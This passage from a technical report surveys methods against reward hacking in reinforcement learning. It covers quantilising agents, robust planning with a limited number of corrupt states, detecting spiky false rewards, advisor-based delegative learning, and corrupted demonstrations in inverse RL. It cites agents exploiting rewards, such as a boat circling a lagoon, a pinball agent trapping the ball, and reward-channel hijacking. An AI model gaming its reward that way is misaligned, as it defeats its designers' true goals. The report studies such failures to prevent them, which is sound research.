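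They also speculate about two of their motivating examples. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than ordinary play, so a quantilising agent might give up about that much observed reward to choose from a large range of winning policies. An agent that hijacks its own reward channel may get far more observed reward than it would from any policy that leaves the channel alone. But hijacking may also take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case an agent choosing at random among good policies would seldom do it.

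### Quantilising over actions

Taylor's original version chooses among actions rather than states, starting from a base distribution such as the behaviour of human demonstrators. As Carey (2019) restates it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the agent ranks the actions by the reward it has been given and samples from the top share ℓ of the base distribution. With ℓ = 1 it imitates the demonstrators, and as ℓ approaches 0 it comes closer to picking the highest-reward action among those the demonstrators sometimes take.

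Such an agent takes each action at most 1/ℓ times as often as the demonstrators do. If their behaviour has an average hidden cost of k, meaning a cost that the given reward leaves out, the agent's average hidden cost is at most k/ℓ. For example, an agent that samples from the top tenth can multiply the demonstrators' hidden cost by at most ten. In this report's own translation, the first step in the proof of Theorem 23 is the same argument with a uniform base distribution over states. A share q/n of the states is corrupt and the agent samples from a share |S^δ|/n, so dividing the first share by the second gives q/|S^δ|.

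Carey shows that quantilising gives the best possible guarantee if the given reward can overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it by only a limited amount. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* makes the related point that quantilising obtains the most given reward if an agent may take each action at most a fixed number of times as often as the base distribution does.

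If the given reward can also understate the true reward by any amount, the guarantee no longer holds. A few actions that are far better than they look can then offset, in the demonstrators' average, others that are far worse than they look, and the agent may drop the underrated actions and keep the overrated ones. Carey proves that only imitation has a guarantee in that case. A limit on corrupt states avoids this problem because it covers errors in both directions and rewards stay between 0 and 1 (again the report's own inference).

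Carey also tested quantilising on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. A car that had to cross a hill received reward for moving to the right, a one-legged robot received reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, the RL agents exploited the reward and did badly by the true measure, while the quantilisers did better. The strictest quantiliser, which learned from the top 1 percent of demonstrations, also clearly beat plain imitation in the robot task. But quantilising did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilising outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

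*MONA* (2025), a paper on another way to prevent reward hacking, objects that the right quantile and base distribution are hard to choose. In a CRMDP, the limit q determines a threshold, but only if high rewards are as common as the theorem assumes. If the designers divide the shower into thousands of states but treat each other room as a single state, a uniform choice among states will nearly always land in the shower.

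### Why softmax and ε-greedy have no such bound

Most practical RL agents already act partly at random. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it considers best, but with probability ε it takes a random one. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Neither rule has a bound like that of Theorem 23, because both randomize over actions instead of states.

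Everitt and colleagues show this with two states and many actions. One action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward slightly below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Suppose there are 100 actions and the uncorrupted state has a reward of 0.95 (these numbers are this report's own). Both agents prefer the 99 actions that lead to the corrupt state. Even if they chose completely at random, they would reach the uncorrupted state in only one step out of 100 on average, so their regret is at least 0.94 per step at any level of randomness. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 picks each state with probability 1/2, so its regret is 0.475 per step.

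*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a related method to models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The model proposes N candidate actions, and a verifier scores them. As N grows, the top score is more and more likely to belong to a candidate that the verifier overrates. The paper therefore tests a soft selection among 75 candidates, which spreads the probability over several high-scoring ones so that no single mistaken score determines the action. This protects against an isolated error. If most of the high-scoring candidates lead to the same overrated outcome, the selection has the same weakness as softmax in the example with 100 actions (this report's inference).

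### When the agent cannot stay in one state

In most tasks the agent has to keep moving, so it must choose among policies instead of states. Sampling at random from all policies with a high observed reward fails for much the same reason as softmax. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, a large number of these policies may get their high reward from it, and the agent would only be choosing among routes to the same false reward.

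Everitt and colleagues solve this by making different policies draw their reward from different states. They assume that the long-run share of time a fixed policy spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. A state's contribution to a policy is that share multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of states supports a policy at level δ if each member contributes at least δ divided by the size of the set, so that together they contribute at least δ. In their example, a policy cycles through four states and spends a quarter of its time in each. Two of the states have an observed reward of 1, so each contributes 1/4 and together they support the policy at level 1/2.

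The general quantilising agent estimates the value of every fixed policy and looks for non-overlapping supporting sets that together contain as many states as possible. It then draws one state at random from these sets and follows the policy that the state's set supports. This makes a policy with a large set more likely to be chosen, which makes sense because a few corrupt states can spoil only part of the policy's reward.

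The bound, Theorem 28, has the same form as the intermediate step in the simple case. The average regret is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|),

where S^δ is now the union of the sets. If q_i of the states in set i are corrupt, its policy keeps at least δ(1 − q_i/|S_i|) of true reward per step. The agent picks that policy with probability |S_i|/|S^δ|, and in the sum over all sets the individual sizes cancel.

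Suppose there are three sets with one, four and five states, a level of 0.5 and one corrupt state (the example is this report's own). If the corrupt state is alone in its set, the agent picks that set with probability 1/10 and may earn nothing. If the corrupt state is in the set of five, the agent picks that set with probability 1/2 but loses at most a fifth of the guaranteed reward. In both cases the agent can expect at least 0.45 per step.

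The level δ may have to be very low. If a robot spends nine steps out of ten travelling between the places where it earns reward, no policy can average more than 0.1 reward per step, so δ cannot exceed 0.1 and the bound on regret is at least 0.9. The actual regret may be much smaller, because the proof compares the agent with a policy that earns 1 at every step, which no policy can do in that environment. Everitt and colleagues describe the general agent as a theoretical construction unsuitable for practical use. A 5×5 grid with five actions already has about 3 × 10¹⁷ fixed deterministic policies, by this report's count.

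### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. They compared Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration (ε = 0.1), Q-learning with softmax, and three quantilising agents with different thresholds, and ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilising agents.

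| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

In all three grids, Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile, so it averaged about 0.92 observed reward and almost no true reward. With four goals, the quantilising agents averaged about the same observed reward but 70 to 90 times as much true reward.

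The spread is wide because the agent picks one tile and stays there. With four goals and one corrupt tile above the threshold, it should earn 0.9 in four runs out of five and nothing in the fifth. That gives an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36, close to the measured values (this calculation and the rest of the analysis of the grid are this report's own). The theorem limits only the expected loss, so a designer who runs the agent once may still get no reward. An agent could avoid this by picking a new tile every thousand steps. Crossing the grid takes at most eight moves, so it would lose little reward by moving, and each long run would earn close to the average.

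With one goal, the threshold of 0.8 that the theorem suggests for one corrupt state out of 25 gave only 0.049. The theorem bounds regret at 0.36, but it assumes that high rewards are common, and this grid violates that assumption. At a threshold of 0.8, at least a fifth of the tiles, or five, would have to be worth 0.8 or more, and only one was. The grids with two and four goals violate the assumption too.

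The violation does not fully explain the result. Only the goal and the corrupt tile show 0.8 or more, so a uniform choice between them would earn 0.45 on average. Even the intermediate bound, which does not require high rewards to be common, guarantees 0.8 · (1 − 1/2) = 0.4. The three thresholds should also have given the same result, because no tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, but the averages of 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049 over 100 runs differ by far more than chance would produce. The agents in the experiment must have departed from the definition, perhaps by settling before they had found both tiles. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goals but do not explain why. The results for two and four goals are mostly close to what the definition predicts and are the better evidence for the method.

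### Planning for at most D deviating states

A quantilising agent treats all states above its threshold alike. If it also knows the transitions, it can calculate which policy has the highest guaranteed reward given everything it has observed. Researchers in operations research had studied this problem five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to corrupt rewards. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, start from an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are only estimates, which they call nominal values. The usual cautious method plans as if every state had its worst possible values at once. They regard this as too pessimistic and assume instead that at most D states deviate from their nominal values. The planner looks for

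max over policies π of min over admissible values (p, r) of X(π, p, r),

where X is the expected total reward under transition probabilities p and rewards r.

A CRMDP fits this model if D equals q, the observed rewards serve as nominal values, and any reward that deviates from its nominal value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This translation is the report's own. Once the agent has visited every state, the planner takes the minimum over exactly the possible true reward functions that fit the observations.

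Mannor and colleagues justify the limit with a theorem about chance. Suppose each state deviates independently of the others and the expected number of deviating states is A. Then with probability at least 1 − ε the number is no more than

A + ⅓ · log(1/ε) · (1 + √(1 + 18A/log(1/ε))).

If each of 1,000 states deviates with probability 1 percent, A is 10, and there is at least a 95 percent chance that no more than 18 states deviate (this report's own numbers). Designers could set q this way only if faults are independent. A broken relay that serves three rooms would violate that assumption.

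The planning problem is NP-hard if transition probabilities can deviate, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If only rewards can deviate, Mannor and colleagues show that a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The difference arises because rewards do not affect where the agent goes. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under some policy, r(s) the nominal reward and r′(s) the lowest possible one. A deviation in s reduces the agent's expected total reward by d(s) · (r(s) − r′(s)), whatever happens in other states, so the worst case is a deviation in each of the D states with the largest losses. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester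 and Matuschke (2024) explain that the planner can then use linear programming with a subroutine that checks each proposed solution. The subroutine can sort the losses and, if the D largest push the total below the claimed guarantee, return that case as a new constraint. When transitions deviate, a change in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others, so the losses can no longer be calculated separately and added, and even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard.

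The best policy usually has to randomise. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two actions lead to outcomes nominally worth 1, but one of the two may be worth 0. Tossing a coin guarantees 1/2 on average, whereas always choosing the same action could yield 0. Without randomisation, the problem is NP-hard even with two time periods and a single deviating reward. For that case, Wu and colleagues give a fast method that secures roughly a fifth of the best fixed policy's guarantee. For the general problem with deviating rewards, they prove that no fast method can secure any constant fraction unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

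People may still have good reasons to avoid random policies. Wu and colleagues mention patients who would object to a treatment chosen at random, and pedestrians who need to predict what a self-driving car will do. Grand-Clément's (2026) introduction to the field, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, remarks that a random policy delegates part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners. When corruption is fixed and the task is long, a robot can follow a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random (this suggestion is the report's own). If its schedule gives each of four rooms a quarter of its time, it earns the same long-run average reward as a robot that picks a room at random each day. A schedule can't replace random choice when there is only a single, irreversible decision to make.

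### When the agent can observe deviations

Mannor and colleagues also solve a version in which the agent learns of each deviation after it happens. Their example is a helicopter pilot who plans a route and can see whether a storm breaks out. The limit D now applies to time steps, and the planner imagines an opponent, Nature, who can cause up to D deviations over the whole task. This problem is tractable even when transitions can deviate, because the planner can work backwards from the end and track how many deviations Nature has left.

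Let v_t(s, d) be the highest reward the agent can guarantee from step t onwards, if it is in state s and Nature has d deviations left. After the last step this value is 0. For every earlier step and every action, the planner calculates two totals, each the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

- the total with nominal values and d deviations still left,
- the lowest total that Nature can cause by deviating now, with d − 1 left afterwards.

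The guarantee for the action is the smaller of the two, or the nominal total if d = 0. The planner picks the action with the largest guarantee, records it for that state, step and d, and moves back one step.

In an example constructed for this report, a robot has two evenings left and Nature has one deviation. The kitchen is nominally worth 0.8 but may drop to 0, and the hallway is always worth 0.1. On the last evening, the robot can guarantee 0.1 by choosing the hallway if Nature still has its deviation, and 0.8 by choosing the kitchen if not. Choosing the kitchen on the first evening therefore yields a total of 0.8 + 0.1 if Nature doesn't deviate and 0 + 0.8 if it does, which guarantees at least 0.8. Choosing the hallway first guarantees only 0.1 + 0.1. The robot should therefore start in the kitchen, then choose the second evening's room based on whether Nature has deviated.

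Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days and occasionally faces a rush of customers. With a suitable D, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one computed using the true probability of a rush. Planning for no rushes, or for a rush every day, gave worse results. Mannor, Mebel and Xu later extended the approach to a wider class of limits in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*.

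But this version does not suit corrupt rewards. A robot in the shower never learns that the reward was false, so it cannot count how many deviations remain. The limit also applies to time steps, so a robot that stays in the shower would use up a limit of ten in ten steps, even though the shower counts only once toward q. A CRMDP matches the earlier version, with fixed deviations that the agent cannot see and that affect only rewards.

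### Five states, one of them possibly false

In the simplest case of that version, the agent makes a single choice among states (the whole example is this report's own). Suppose five states show rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If the agent picks state i with probability p_i, it expects the sum of all the products p_i · r_i as long as the observed rewards r_i are true. In the worst case the state with the largest product is really worth 0. The guaranteed reward is therefore

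Σ p_i · r_i − max p_i · r_i.

Always picking the best-looking state guarantees 0. Choosing uniformly among the top four, as a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 does, guarantees 0.925 − 0.25 = 0.675. The agent can improve on this by making each state's probability inversely proportional to its observed reward, so that it loses the same amount whichever of the four is corrupt. The probabilities are then about 0.231 for the first state and 0.256 for each of the other three. Each state contributes about 0.231 to the expected observed reward, so if one is corrupt, the other three still guarantee 0.692.

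No other choice guarantees more. Suppose Nature makes the first state worthless with probability 0.308 and each of the next three with probability 0.231. Each of these four states is then worth 0.692 on average and the fifth is worth 0.1, so the agent's expected reward is at most 0.692 however it chooses.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the agent uses the m best-looking states and at most q are corrupt, equal products guarantee

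(m − q) / Σ (1/r_i), summed over those m states.

The agent should add states in descending order of observed reward as long as the next reward exceeds the guarantee so far. When all m rewards equal δ, the guarantee is δ(1 − q/m), as in the proof for the quantilising agent. In the gridworld with one goal, an agent following this rule would choose the corrupt tile and the goal, which would guarantee 0.47, not counting reward lost to travel. The rule does not require high rewards to be common, because the agent calculates its guarantee from the rewards it has observed.

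Guaranteed reward and worst-case regret can rank strategies differently. Regret is measured against the best available reward, which is 1 if one of the states showing 0.9 is really worthless, but only 0.9 if the first state is. To keep its worst-case regret low, an agent should therefore favour the first state, although maximising guaranteed reward requires picking it less often than the others.

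| Choice | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best-looking state | 0 | 0.900 |
| Uniform among the top four | 0.675 | 0.300 |
| Inversely proportional to observed reward | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 0.308 for the first state, 0.231 for each of the next three | 0.623 | 0.277 |

In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, every policy has a guaranteed reward of 0, so a planner who looks only at guarantees has no reason to prefer one over another. A random choice still has slightly lower worst-case regret than a fixed one.

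## Finding corrupt states through smooth rewards or an advisor

An agent that picks at random among states that appear to have high reward never learns which of them are corrupt, and its guarantee gets weaker as q grows. It needs more knowledge to find the corrupt states without decoupled feedback. Mancuso and colleagues assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar states, so a false reward stands out from the rewards of similar states. Another approach has the agent learn from the actions of an advisor who stays out of corrupt states.

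### Rewards that stand out

Suppose the designers can state a distance d(s, s′) between any two states, such that true rewards never differ by more than the distance:

|Ṙ(s) − Ṙ(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

If two observed rewards differ by more than that, at least one of them must be false. The excess measures how badly the two states conflict, and a state's total violation adds up its conflicts with all other states:

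V(s) = Σ max(0, |R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| − d(s, s′)), summed over all s′.

Mancuso and colleagues call corruption "spiky" when corrupt states break the rule more than honest ones do, and they introduce an algorithm that detects corrupt states on this basis. The exact form of the conditions and of the procedure below is this report's own. As in their paper, a state counts as corrupt here only if its observed reward is false. Detection is then exact if

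(i) all true rewards obey the distance rule;

(ii) every corrupt state conflicts with at least one non-corrupt state;

(iii) every corrupt state has a higher total violation than every non-corrupt state.

The agent visits all the states and checks them in order from highest to lowest total violation, marking as corrupt any that conflicts with an unmarked state. The corrupt states come first in this order, and each conflicts with a non-corrupt state further down, so the agent marks them all. The non-corrupt states conflict only with corrupt ones, which are already marked, so the agent does not mark them.

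Take five rooms in a row, each at a distance of 0.1 from the next (the numbers in this example and its variations are this report's own):

| Room | True reward | Observed reward | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The agent marks room 3, and no conflicts remain. It did not need to know how many rooms were corrupt. With a limit of one corrupt state but no distance rule, it could not have concluded that room 3 was corrupt, because a single room could then have any true reward.

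The procedure fails when most of the rewards in a neighborhood are false. If rooms 2, 3 and 4 all show 1, room 1 has a total violation of 1.8 and every other room has 0.9, so the agent first marks room 1 as corrupt even though its reward is true. This error could occur if the designers have divided a shower into thousands of positions, because the positions all show the same false reward and so add nothing to one another's total violation.

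Some false rewards also do not stand out. The boat in CoastRunners earned ordinary points for each target in the lagoon, as it would have elsewhere on the course, so comparing neighbouring rewards would probably have revealed nothing unusual.

### Bounds on a corrupt state's reward

Once the agent knows which states are honest, it can use them to estimate the others. Mancuso and colleagues set a lower and an upper bound on the true reward of a corrupt state s. Each honest state s′ limits it to the range from R̂(s′) − d(s, s′) to R̂(s′) + d(s, s′), so the best bounds are

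highest R̂(s′) − d(s, s′) ≤ Ṙ(s) ≤ lowest R̂(s′) + d(s, s′),

where the highest and lowest values are taken over all honest states. In the example, room 4 shows that room 3 is worth at least 0.3, and room 2 shows that it is worth at most 0.4.

A cautious agent can now plan as if each corrupt state's reward equaled its lower bound. The resulting policy is optimal if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. The argument, again this report's own, is that replacing rewards with lower bounds does not change what such an optimal policy earns. The agent's policy earns at least as much under the lower bounds, and its true reward is at least as high as that.

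If every optimal policy passes through corrupt states, the agent may lose at most the gap between the bounds on a corrupt state's reward for each visit the optimal policy would make to that state. This gap is never more than twice the distance to the nearest honest state, and in the row of rooms it is 0.1. The agent therefore loses little from an isolated corrupt state, even if it cannot determine the state's reward, but may lose a great deal from a corrupt state far from any honest one.

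### Two gridworlds

Mancuso and colleagues tested their algorithm in two simple gridworlds. It detected the corrupt states, and the agent still learned the optimal policy.

However, the researchers supplied the distance by hand and left learning it to future work. The experiments confirm that detection works when designers know how quickly rewards can change, but they don't measure how often designers know this.

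Comparing every pair of states also takes much more computation in larger environments. There are 300 pairs among 25 states, but about 500 billion among a million, so a large environment would require a way to compare each state only with nearby ones.

### Adding a limit on corrupt states

Mancuso and colleagues assume that false rewards stand out. If we instead assume that at most q states are corrupt, the agent can tolerate false rewards of any size and in any arrangement. The derivation below is original to this report.

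Let s be the state in question, and let s₁ to sₘ be m neighbours at distances d₁ to dₘ. Each neighbour implies an interval for the reward of s:

R̂(sᵢ) − dᵢ to R̂(sᵢ) + dᵢ.

If a neighbour is non-corrupt, its interval contains the true reward of s. At most q neighbours are corrupt, so the true reward lies in at least m − q of the intervals. The agent can search for any value x that lies in at least m − q of them. At least one such value exists, since the true reward is one.

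How far can x be from the truth? The intervals that miss x number at most q, and so do those that miss the truth. If m exceeds 2q, at least one interval therefore contains both. No interval is wider than twice the largest neighbour distance D, and so

|x − Ṙ(s)| ≤ 2D.

Majority voting places the same condition, m > 2q, on observers. Here the agent sees only the reward of its current state, and the distance rule makes each neighbour an approximate observer. If all the distances were 0, the bound would be 0 and the agent would recover the reward exactly.

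The state itself can serve as one of its own neighbours, at distance 0. For the centre tile of a 5×5 grid with a distance of 0.1 per step, this gives:

| Neighbours used | Number m | Largest q | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one step | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Within two steps | 13 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Within three steps | 21 | 10 | 0.6 |
| The whole grid | 25 | 12 | 0.8 |

To allow for more corrupt tiles, the agent must consult tiles further away, and these restrict the reward less. With q = 12, the bound is almost as wide as the range of possible rewards.

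Sometimes the agent can do much better than the bound. Suppose that q = 1, the shower shows 0.25, and three neighbours at a distance of 0.1 show 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If the shower were corrupt, all three neighbours would be honest. The shower's reward would then have to be at most 0.3 because of the first neighbour and at least 0.8 because of the third. This is impossible, so the shower's reward is exactly 0.25. Under the limit on corrupt states alone, an agent that saw only the current state's reward could not identify any risky state's reward. The distance rule makes some of these rewards identifiable because it excludes most of the reward functions that differ from the observations in a single state.

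### Who supplies the distance

The distance between two states has to describe how much their true rewards can differ, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Physical distance is a poor substitute. The true reward may be 0.8 when a robot is washing dishes at the sink and only 0.1 when it stands idle a step away. The designers have to know that these states are far apart in value, even if they do not know which is better.

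If the distance is too large, the agent misses corruption. With a distance of 0.7 between adjacent rooms instead of 0.1, the five rooms above produce no conflicts, and the agent accepts the false reward of 1 in room 3.

If the distance is too small, the agent marks uncorrupted states as corrupt. With 0.02 between adjacent rooms, it marks rooms 3, 1, 2 and 5 in turn and keeps only room 4. It also draws false conclusions about the rooms it has marked. For example, it infers from room 4 that room 5's reward is between 0.38 and 0.42, when the true reward is 0.5, as the sensor showed. The error may be most harmful for a single state that is much better than its surroundings, because the agent would treat that state as it treats the shower.

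*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption about which situations are alike. In its medical example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so measuring the distance between them by size seems reasonable. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, that measure would be wrong, and a better description of the state would put the two spots far apart.

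Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent may not need the full description. Their agent only has to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about, which amounts to recognising unfamiliar situations. They admit that even this is difficult. Detecting spiky corruption requires more, because the agent has to compare a distance with a difference in reward.

### An advisor who avoids corrupt states

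Designers who cannot specify a distance between states may still know someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Vanessa Kosoy (2017) studies an agent that, at each step, either chooses an action itself or lets an advisor choose. When the advisor chooses, the agent sees both the action and what follows. In corrupt states, neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable.

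Kosoy is mainly concerned with traps, which are mistakes that no later behaviour can undo. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example with two environments and two actions. In the first environment, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In the second, the effects of the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot safely find out, so every algorithm loses heavily in at least one of them. An advisor who knows which action to avoid solves the problem.

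A corrupt state poses a similar problem even if the agent can leave it, because visiting it and observing its reward does not reveal the corruption. The advisor's behaviour can provide this information.

In an example made up for this report, the robot starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely. Either the shower's sensor works and standing there is the best thing to do, or water short-circuits the sensor. The owner knows which is true. Each time the robot delegates, the owner chooses the shower with a probability of more than 10 percent if it is best, and never if it is corrupt. One visit at the owner's direction would therefore prove that the sensor works. Each time the owner chooses something else, that hypothesis becomes less likely, and after 44 such choices in a row the robot can be more than 99 percent sure that the shower is corrupt, without ever having read the reward there.

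### The algorithm

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works, how the advisor behaves and, in the version with corruption, which states are corrupt. At the start of each time interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and tries to follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

The agent takes an action on its own only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it normally delegates and updates its beliefs after seeing what the advisor does. It drops hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold, because a single very unlikely hypothesis could otherwise force it to keep delegating.

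In the example, the robot may draw the hypothesis that the shower is best. It still does not walk in, because the owner would never walk in under the other hypothesis.

### What Kosoy demands of the advisor

In place of a limit on corrupt states, Kosoy requires the advisor to be "locally sane". The agent has to start in an uncorrupt state. In every uncorrupt state, four conditions must hold:

- No action that the advisor might take can lead to a corrupt state.
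- The advisor never takes an action that loses value in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- With a probability of more than ε, the advisor takes an action that is close to optimal.
- Some action that is optimal to an even closer approximation is certain to lead to another uncorrupt state.

The advisor may behave in any way in corrupt states, and it does not have to be good at the task. An earlier version of Kosoy's theory required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice, but here the advisor only needs to choose it with a small fixed probability. The last condition concerns the environment more than the advisor, because it rules out cases where the agent would have to pass through corrupt states to do well.

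Any number of states may be corrupt. In a grid of 25 tiles, 24 could be corrupt as long as the agent starts on the remaining one, can stay there, and could hardly do better elsewhere (this is the report's own inference). Majority voting without safe observers would fail with far fewer corrupt states. But if the shower's sensor were broken and standing in the shower were still the best thing to do, the last condition would fail, and the agent would stay away and miss the reward.

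Kosoy also assumes that the hypotheses agree on a state's reward whenever they agree that the state is uncorrupt. The robot may be unsure whether the kitchen's sensor works, but it must know what reward the kitchen gives if the sensor works. The true environment must also be among the hypotheses. If no hypothesis allows for a short circuit in the shower, the algorithm doesn't make the robot ask before entering.

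### What Kosoy proves

Kosoy discounts future rewards, so that a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. The number 1/(1 − γ) then serves as the agent's planning horizon, and regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under the conditions above, the regret is at most of the order of

(1 − γ)^(1/4).

It therefore tends to zero as the horizon grows, and making the horizon 16 times as long halves the bound. The agent is compared with the best policy in the true environment, so it can end up performing far better than its advisor. For a countably infinite list of hypotheses, Kosoy proves only that the agent can still learn to act almost optimally, without giving a rate that holds for all of them.

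To handle corruption, Kosoy's proof merges all corrupt states in each hypothesis into one dead end where the reward is 0 forever. An advisor who is locally sane in the original environment never enters a trap in the altered one, so the theorem for environments without corruption applies. Because true rewards are never below 0, the agent does at least as well in the real environment as in the altered one. Merging the states barely lowers the best achievable reward, because a nearly optimal course of action avoids the corrupt states anyway. The agent that plans with lower bounds on corrupt rewards uses the same kind of pessimism, although the distance rule often gives it a bound well above 0.

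Kosoy's 2019 paper, which treats traps but not corrupt states, also bounds the number of delegations. This bound grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so it about doubles when the horizon is 16 times as long. The regret bound, however, contains the factor N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and by this report's own calculation the regret bound falls below 1 only for a horizon of more than a trillion steps, unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is small. Like the learning time for majority voting, the result shows that learning is possible but not that it is fast.

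The demands on the advisor are a more serious limitation. Kosoy calls them "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The theory therefore cannot describe an AI system that prevents disasters its human operators could not. In the earlier shower example, an owner who doesn't know about the leak will sometimes send the robot into the shower, which violates the first condition, and the robot will conclude that showers are safe.

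### Combining an advisor with a distance

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses about a finite world. Plaut and colleagues replace this list with a distance between states and allow infinitely many states. Their agent records each state in which it asked for help and what the advisor (whom they call a mentor) did there. In a new state, it takes its default action if the record shows the mentor taking that action in a similar state. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does.

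This algorithm never uses observed rewards, so false rewards cannot mislead it, however many states are corrupt (this inference is the report's own). It learns only from the mentor's actions, so those must still be good. The guarantee is that the agent's average loss per step, relative to the mentor's performance, tends to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. A mentor who stays in the short-circuited shower would teach the agent to do the same. Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but only by relying on the rewards in uncorrupt states.

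*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, any algorithm either needs excessive supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor can always avoid catastrophe and the agent can transfer what it learns to similar states. That paper and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, which builds on it, avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

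The number of questions depends heavily on how many dimensions the agent needs to describe a state. With n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues bound it by a quantity that grows like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

over T steps. For a million steps and one dimension, this is about 32,000 questions if one ignores the constants. For ten dimensions it is more than 530,000, or over half of all steps (both figures are this report's own). The share does fall as T grows, but in ten dimensions the agent would need about four million times as many steps to halve it.

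## Corrupted demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

Like an agent with an advisor, an agent in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) depends on another person's behaviour. It may fail to find the true reward for two reasons. First, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if the expert never errs and the agent sees every action correctly. Second, some of the observed behaviour may be corrupt because the expert made a mistake or cheated, or because the agent misread the action.

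### Ambiguity without corruption

Suppose a robot's owner always has it wash the dishes (outcome A) and never dust the shelves (outcome B). If the owner chooses well, A is worth at least as much as B. The rewards could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.51 and 0.5, and no number of further choices between A and B will show which. Other kinds of choices can. If the owner would rather toss a coin between A and an outcome worth 0 than have B for certain, then A is worth at least twice as much as B. (The household examples in this section are this report's own.)

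Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe such ambiguity with feasible sets. Each piece of feedback restricts the true reward function to the set of functions that fit it. If the feedback is that an expert's policy is optimal, the set contains every reward function under which no other policy earns more. If the feedback is that one course of events is at least as good as another, the set contains every function under which the first earns at least as much. With N pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection

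R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R_N.

More feedback can only shrink this set, and the true reward function stays in it as long as every piece of feedback is true.

No demonstration can rule out a constant reward function, because every behaviour is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same.

### Dropping any q demonstrations

Now suppose that the behaviour the agent observes may be false in at most q of N states, and that each state supplies one demonstration. The true reward function then has to fit at least N − q of the demonstrations, but the agent does not know which. It can drop any q demonstrations, intersect the sets for the rest, and do this for every possible choice of q. The feasible set becomes the union of the results:

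R(q) = ⋃ ( ⋂ Rᵢ over all i not in D ), over all sets D of q demonstrations.

A reward function belongs to R(q) if and only if it conflicts with at most q demonstrations. (The formula and its consequences are this report's own.) If a state supplies several demonstrations, the agent has to drop them together, because a corrupt state can make all of them false. The same union works for preference data with some flipped labels.

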